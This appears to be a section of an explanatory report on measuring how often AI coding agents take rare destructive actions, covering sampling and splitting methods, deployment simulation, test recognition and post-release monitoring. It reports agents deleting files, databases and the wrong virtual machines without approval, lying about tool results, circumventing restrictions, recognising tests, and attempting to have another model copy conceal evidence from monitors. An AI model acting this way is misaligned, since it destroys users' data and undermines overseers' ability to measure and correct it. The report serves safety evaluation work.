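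Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, using two small models. In most of their tests, the event was a certain word appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens. They could work out the true probability because a model assigns some probability to the word at every step, so even runs without the word contribute information. They trained an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of the GPT-2 estimates made with 128 samples after training were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

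Combinations of words were harder. For text containing three given words in any order, the method needed about an eleventh as much computing as direct sampling when the probability was 4 in a million, but nearly twice as much as direct sampling when it was 8 in 100,000. A destructive run also often involves a combination of steps, such as finding a credential, using it and sending a delete request, spread over far more than 50 tokens. None of these three studies tested an agent with tools. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but have not tried it.

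### Branching from near misses

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones, each conditional on the one before, and does not require altering the model. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) traces the method to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951.

Take a scenario in which an agent can delete a live database only by opening a file that contains a production credential, logging in with it and then sending the delete request. The risk is

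P(opens file) × P(logs in, if it opened the file) × P(deletes, if it logged in)

The tester runs the agent from the beginning and saves the complete state of every run that opens the file. The tester then starts many new runs from each saved state, saves the state of those that log in, and starts more runs from there.

| Stage | Starting states | Runs from each | Total runs | Runs that succeed | Share |
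|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the file | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Logs in | 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Deletes the database | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |

The estimate is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 10,000. It took 6,000 runs, two thirds of which started partway through. With 6,000 ordinary runs, the chance of seeing no deletions would be 55%. If all the saved states at each stage are equally dangerous, the standard error is about 20% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 260,000 runs to be as precise.

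With too few branches, the simulation runs out of near misses, and too many branches waste effort. A 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues, cited in *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026), suggests keeping the expected number of runs stable from stage to stage, as in the table.

Saved states are rarely equally dangerous. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the runs that open the file have already misread the task and always go on to log in, while the others never do. The true share that log in is still 5%, but there is a 13% chance that none of the 40 saved states is dangerous, in which case none of the 2,000 second-stage runs will log in. The tester would then need more runs from the beginning, because more branches from the same states would give the same result. Similarly, a test with too few scenarios needs new scenarios rather than more repetitions.

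The simple product also leaves out deletions that skip a stage, for example when a script the agent runs already has production access. Giving each run a weight allows the estimate to include them. A run that opens the file splits into 50 copies with a weight of 1/50 each, and a copy that logs in splits into 20 with a weight of 1/1,000 each. Every other run continues to its end with its weight unchanged. The estimate is the total weight of all the deletions divided by the 2,000 original runs. The 200 deletions have a total weight of 0.2, which again gives 1 in 10,000. A single deletion by a run that had never split would have a weight of 1 and would raise the estimate to 6 in 10,000. That figure would be rough, but the tester would learn that the other route exists.

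### What splitting requires

The tester needs a good measure of how close a run is to the event. Yang and colleagues point out that a deletion either happens or doesn't, so the outcome doesn't show how close a harmless run came. The ideal measure would be the chance that the run will still end in a deletion, but calculating that is the original problem. Testers have to use a substitute, such as the stages in the example, which are a guess about how deletions happen.

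*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measure used to group partly written answers matters. The method keeps a fixed number of these answers and, at intervals, groups them by how likely they seem to end in the event. It gives each group about the same number of continuations and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The paper proves that the estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped.

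But a poor grouping can make the method worse than direct sampling. In one test, a small story-writing model had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of producing a toxic story. Random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by how toxic the text was so far was about 0.4 times as efficient, presumably because the opening of a story contains few clues. The best version tested used the model's internal activity early on and the toxicity score later, and was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Even then, estimates from 14,336 samples had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself.

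Splitting has an advantage if the definition of the event later changes, because all the runs come from the original model. Liu and colleagues widened their definition to include milder toxicity and reused the same samples. Angell and colleagues' method, set up for the narrower definition, underestimated the new probability by 58%, while the splitting estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A tester who had built a proposal around deleted databases would have the same problem after deciding to count overwritten files too.

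Splitting an agent's run also requires a copy of the environment. The tester has to restore the files, databases, running jobs and conversation exactly as they were, including any reasoning the agent has kept. Virtual machine snapshots can restore much of this, but testers can't usually rewind an outside service such as a cloud provider, so they would have to simulate it. A simulation that contradicts what the agent saw earlier could change how the agent behaves.

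Splitting doesn't require token probabilities, so testers can use it on models they reach only through a provider's interface. Importance sampling needs the probability of each run under both the original agent and the proposal, and creating an altered copy generally requires access to the model itself. Anthropic's replays of staff sessions, which start just before the damage, resemble the last stage of a splitting test. They lack the earlier stages that would show how often agents reach that point.

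### Rare behaviour in closed models

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to prompts, using only a model's input and output text. They measure how often models waste computing by writing extremely long or repetitive answers. They define a distribution of prompts by converting random numbers into 40-token strings, using the vocabulary of a small open model. Changing the numbers slightly usually gives a similar prompt, so they can search near the prompts that produced the longest answers.

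For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 492 tokens. Starting from those 100 prompts, they made small random changes, keeping a change only if the new answer also had at least 492 tokens, until they had another group of 1,000. The longest tenth of that group had at least 1,022 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next had at least 2,243. In the final group, 23.3% reached the target of 6,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore

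0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 2.3 in 10,000

This took 3,700 answers, and the same number of direct samples would have included fewer than one such answer on average. Eshra and colleagues also report estimates from as few as 200 answers, but in those cases at least a tenth of the prompts caused the behaviour, so ordinary counting was enough.

The estimates depend heavily on the prompts. The estimated rate of extreme repetition by Qwen3.8-27B was 5.0% with prompts based on one small model and 0.09% with prompts based on another. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer these figures for comparing models on the same prompts, not as deployment rates. Their estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

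This method suits answer length because an answer has to pass 1,000 tokens before it can reach 6,000. Destructive actions often have no such intermediate steps. An agent that deletes a few temporary files without permission may be no closer to deleting a database than one that deletes nothing, so a severity score based on the number of deleted files could misdirect the search.

### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

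*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating the probability of rare events from exploring what they look like. Adversarial search, or red teaming, is mainly used for exploring. Suppose a red team tries 10,000 instructions, repeatedly refining the most promising ones, and finds one that makes an agent delete a database in 30% of runs. That 30% is the risk for a single scenario. Neither it nor the share of the 10,000 attempts in which the agent failed is the agent's failure rate in deployment, because the team was looking for dangerous instructions.

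As with the developers' provoked tests, the tester needs to know how often users give that instruction or one like it. If such instructions appear in 1 in 1,000 real runs, they add 3 in 10,000 to the per-run risk. The agent's total risk is at least that high, and it may be higher because the red team may have missed other dangerous instructions.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can serve as a proposal for importance sampling if the tester can calculate, for each input, the ratio of its probability in the distribution of interest to the probability that the method generates it. They built their random walk by adapting an existing automated attack in this way. People who revise their attempts by intuition cannot supply these probabilities, but what they find is still useful for fixing the agent and for choosing the stages of a splitting test.

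An unsuccessful search doesn't put an upper bound on the rate either. The rule of three doesn't apply to 10,000 failed attacks, because they aren't random draws from the deployment mix. The agent might still delete something in response to an ordinary request that no attacker tried.

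## Estimating destructive-action rates from real or simulated deployment

Developers already have many realistic scenarios from people's conversations and coding sessions with earlier models. In deployment simulation, a developer replays these with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. The developer can then check the estimate by monitoring real runs.

### How deployment simulation works

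Williams and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Audit the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Have a grader model label every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
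5. After release, run the same graders on real replies and compare.

Because step 1 is random, a simulated deployment directly estimates p, the per-run risk, for the mix of work in the sample. Anthropic's replays of damaging sessions could not provide this estimate. The method's main simplification is generating only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how users would respond to the new model. Simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

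The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a tool. None was a destructive action, so the results show how well the method forecasts rare misbehaviour in chat and are only indirect evidence of how well it would forecast actions such as deleting a database.

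### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours in each of three releases), the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model, and any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the outcomes, but reusing the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, gives 0.87. The preregistered test found no evidence that simulation beat this method overall. Simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

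Simulation did well at predicting whether rates would rise or fall, which is mostly what a developer wants to know. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual test 7 times. Three of the usual test's six misses were ties, because it had found no extremist content from any model. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any test designed to provoke failures, since a model that does better on hard cases may not do better in ordinary use.

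The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

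The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. All five GPT-5.4 forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

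To find the cause, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the model and conversations the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from that environment. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Destructive actions also depend on tools, so flaws in the simulated environment could distort forecasts of them too.

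The check in step 5 is also harder than it looks. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. By the next release, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often.

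### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a coding session is harder than replaying a chat. A session may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services. The tester usually can't restore all of these to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-5.4, write the tool responses. They tried this on roughly 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex. The simulator had four sources of help:

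- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to online services

Another model judged realism by comparing the real continuation with the simulated one and picking the one it thought was real. A perfect simulation would be picked half the time. The simulated version was picked 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it.

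This is a large improvement, but a simulator that was perfect in 99% of sessions and obviously fake in the other 1% would also average 49.5%. Destructive actions happen in far fewer than 1% of runs, and could be concentrated in the sessions that are hardest to simulate, such as those with stray credentials or unusual servers. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself is a more direct check, and it gave rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real use.

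### Whether the model recognises a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will understate the risk. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in three ways, using GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real ChatGPT use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is being tested | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
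| The model's reasoning considers how its work will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

Simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures. The clues in conventional tests were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations that looked like tests mainly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

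The first measure is the most convincing. If a separate copy of the model is told to look for signs of a test and still classes most simulated conversations as real, the model in the conversation probably can't tell either. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is less convincing, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the safety group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have noticed less, or it may have noticed just as much and not mentioned it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, did observe Sol reasoning about its test environment.

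These figures are for chat, and an agent has more opportunities to notice that its environment is simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 commented on inconsistent tool results in Anthropic's simulated production test, and a replayed coding session could contain similar inconsistencies.

### The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI used the agentic version of the method for GPT-5.6 Sol. It took partial sessions from its staff's work with GPT-5.5 and an unfinished version of Sol, then had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue each one. A monitor categorized each result and rated its severity from 0 to 4. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared sessions for realism, it chose the simulated version 42% of the time.

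The forecast focused on severity 3, which covers misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The card's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval, disabling monitoring systems, and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

OpenAI gives the rates only in a chart, and people have quoted two very different numbers from it. Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* gives the rates of destructive behaviour as 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Transformer reports that the longest bar is 0.251%, or about 1 in 400, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6: The System Card* identifies that bar as circumventing restrictions. Both numbers can be right if each bar is a separate category. In that case, 0.019% is the rate of severity-3 destructive actions alone, about 1 in 5,300, and the rate of all severity-3 behaviour is more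 than ten times higher.

The sixfold increase is probably more reliable than the 0.019% itself, because both models continued the same sessions with the same simulator, so many of the simulator's errors would cancel out. OpenAI also saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol. The increase could still be partly chance, since the card's text doesn't state the number of sessions. By the earlier calculation for these two rates, a test would usually miss the difference with 20,000 sessions per model and usually detect it with 100,000.

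Better detection could also explain part of the increase. The monitor detects misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and in a separate test OpenAI found that Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 does. Detection could explain the whole increase only if the monitor caught GPT-5.5's destructive actions less than a sixth as often as Sol's, which seems unlikely.

OpenAI attributes the increase partly to the model's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's staff often use. In one internal case, a user approved the deletion of three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost.

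### The deletions of July 2026

OpenAI published a first version of the system card on 26 June and released the model generally on 9 July. Within a week, developers were reporting lost data. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, describes three cases:

- Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on a Mac after the agent ran `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files permanently.
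- Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost the contents of a live production database. A screenshot showed the agent saying that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests".
- Joey Kudish reported that a second agent working under Sol received a wrong or incomplete file path and began deleting a home directory. Kudish recovered the files from backups.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox and no automatic review of commands. On Mac and Linux computers, a variable called `$HOME` holds the location of the user's personal folder. He said the model had tried to change this variable to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

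This fits Shumer's case and possibly Kudish's. It doesn't explain how Lemos's database was emptied, since integration tests can clear a database without touching `$HOME`. Lemos was also using full-access mode, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*.

On 16 July, OpenAI updated Codex to block more forms of the forced-deletion command and to explain why it had rejected a command. Vaughan points out that a list of known patterns can't cover every destructive command. For example, such a list would not stop an agent from running a project's own tests against the wrong database. The sandbox protects files more broadly because, by default, it prevents the agent from writing outside the project folder.

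Automatic review, in which a second model checks risky commands, has also had problems. Vaughan reports that OpenAI reversed a faulty change to the reviewer's instructions on 13 July, days after Sol's release. In April, the reviewer had approved deleting a user's entire project after the agent decided its rewrite was complete enough to clean up the old version. Vaughan also writes that every reported Sol deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox, a stronger claim than Sottiaux's "most commonly".

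### What the forecast got right and what it left open

About two weeks before general release, the forecast identified the right kind of problem, which an ordinary capability benchmark would not have shown. It predicted that Sol would take destructive actions more often than GPT-5.5, and the card's example involving the wrong virtual machines resembles what later happened to users.

The card warns that its results do not directly measure how safe Sol would be outside OpenAI, including how often it would destroy data, because staff and customers use the model differently. Customers might use lower reasoning settings, which could reduce the risk, or supervise the agent less closely, which could increase losses.

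The forecast also counted destructive actions rather than losses, and the number of losses depended heavily on permissions. Suppose the true rate was 0.019% in every permission mode and the sandbox stopped every destructive action it covered. There would be about 2 losses per 100,000 runs if 10% of runs used full-access mode, and nearly 10 if half did. People who switch off the sandbox may also give the agent longer and riskier work, which would raise the losses.

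A rate for a whole category also does not identify the causes. If one mistake with `$HOME` caused many of the deletions, a developer could have prevented them with a narrow fix, but only after finding the mistake by reading individual cases.

The July reports can't show whether 0.019% was accurate, because "a handful of reports" doesn't give the number of affected runs or their share of all runs. Codex had about 5 million weekly users in early June. If each had done one run a week with Sol, the simulated rate would imply about 950 destructive actions a week, compared with 150 for GPT-5.5. A handful of public complaints is compatible with 950, since most of the damage could have been minor, recoverable or unnoticed, but it is also compatible with a much lower rate.

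At GPT-5.5's simulated rate, a user would need about 33,000 runs to expect one destructive action of any kind, so personal experience is no better as a guide. This applies to Lemos's statement that no other model had ever deleted a production database in this way. Testing the forecast would require OpenAI to publish the number of confirmed deletions and the number of runs, preferably separated by access mode.

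OpenAI's main advice to users was to supervise the agent, particularly during long tasks. Mowshowitz and Transformer both object that people use agents to avoid that kind of supervision.

### Monitoring after release

Some failures are too rare for any practical simulation to detect reliably. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. Their 120,000 coding sessions would have had a similar chance of including a one-in-a-million failure. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but that may fail if the danger comes from a new ability or tool that the old conversations never involved.

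Real use provides a much larger sample. OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of coding-agent runs by its staff, and a failure that happens once in a million runs should appear about 30 times in 30 million. Real use also removes the need to simulate tools or guess the mix of tasks. But the published rates are difficult to compare, as shown in the next table, which includes the simulated rates for Sol.

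| Model or data | What counts | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated | Severity-3 destructive actions | 0.019% | Continued sessions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated | Severity-3 circumvention of restrictions | 0.25% | Continued sessions |
| Claude Opus 5, monitored | Attempts to get round restrictions | Below 0.01% | Completions |
| Anthropic staff's Claude Code use | Flags for destructive behaviour | 1–2% | Sessions |
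| Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, monitored | Clear cover-ups | Below 0.0001% | Transcripts |

Opus 5's rate of circumventing restrictions is per completion rather than per run, which may exaggerate how much higher Sol's rate is. Sol's rate appears at least 25 times as high, but if a run has 11 completions, about the average number of tool calls per request in *TraceLab*, Opus 5's rate could be up to 0.11% per run. Sol's rate would then be only about twice as high, before allowing for differences in definitions and tasks.

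A denominator can also include runs in which nothing could have gone wrong. If only one run in 20 gives the agent access to anything valuable, the destructive-action rate among those runs is 20 times the overall rate. An operator whose agents always work on production systems should use the higher figure.

The numerator is also incomplete. OpenAI's ChatGPT data left out business accounts, temporary chats and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. User reports cover only damage that someone noticed and blamed on the agent, so Mowshowitz treats such rates as a lower bound. Automatic monitors make the judge errors described earlier, and monitors that rely on the model's reasoning will catch less if that reasoning becomes less revealing.

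A monitor that misses some cases can still show whether a new model is worse than the last, as long as it misses the same share for both. But if the new model's true rate is three times its predecessor's and the monitor's sensitivity falls from 80% to 10%, the measured rate falls by more than 60%. METR raises this possibility for later models because the incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. METR would be more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that evaluators can't settle this with an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

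Concealment is probably a smaller problem for accidental deletions, because the data is missing afterward. A cloud provider such as Railway could count how often customers undo an agent's deletion, without relying on anything the agent wrote.

The most serious drawback of monitoring is that it detects failures only after they have happened. If a monitor catches half of all destructive actions and a developer acts after ten confirmed cases, about 20 will have happened by then, however rare they are. Reaching that point would take roughly 100,000 runs at a rate of 1 in 5,300, or 200 million at a rate of 1 in 10 million.
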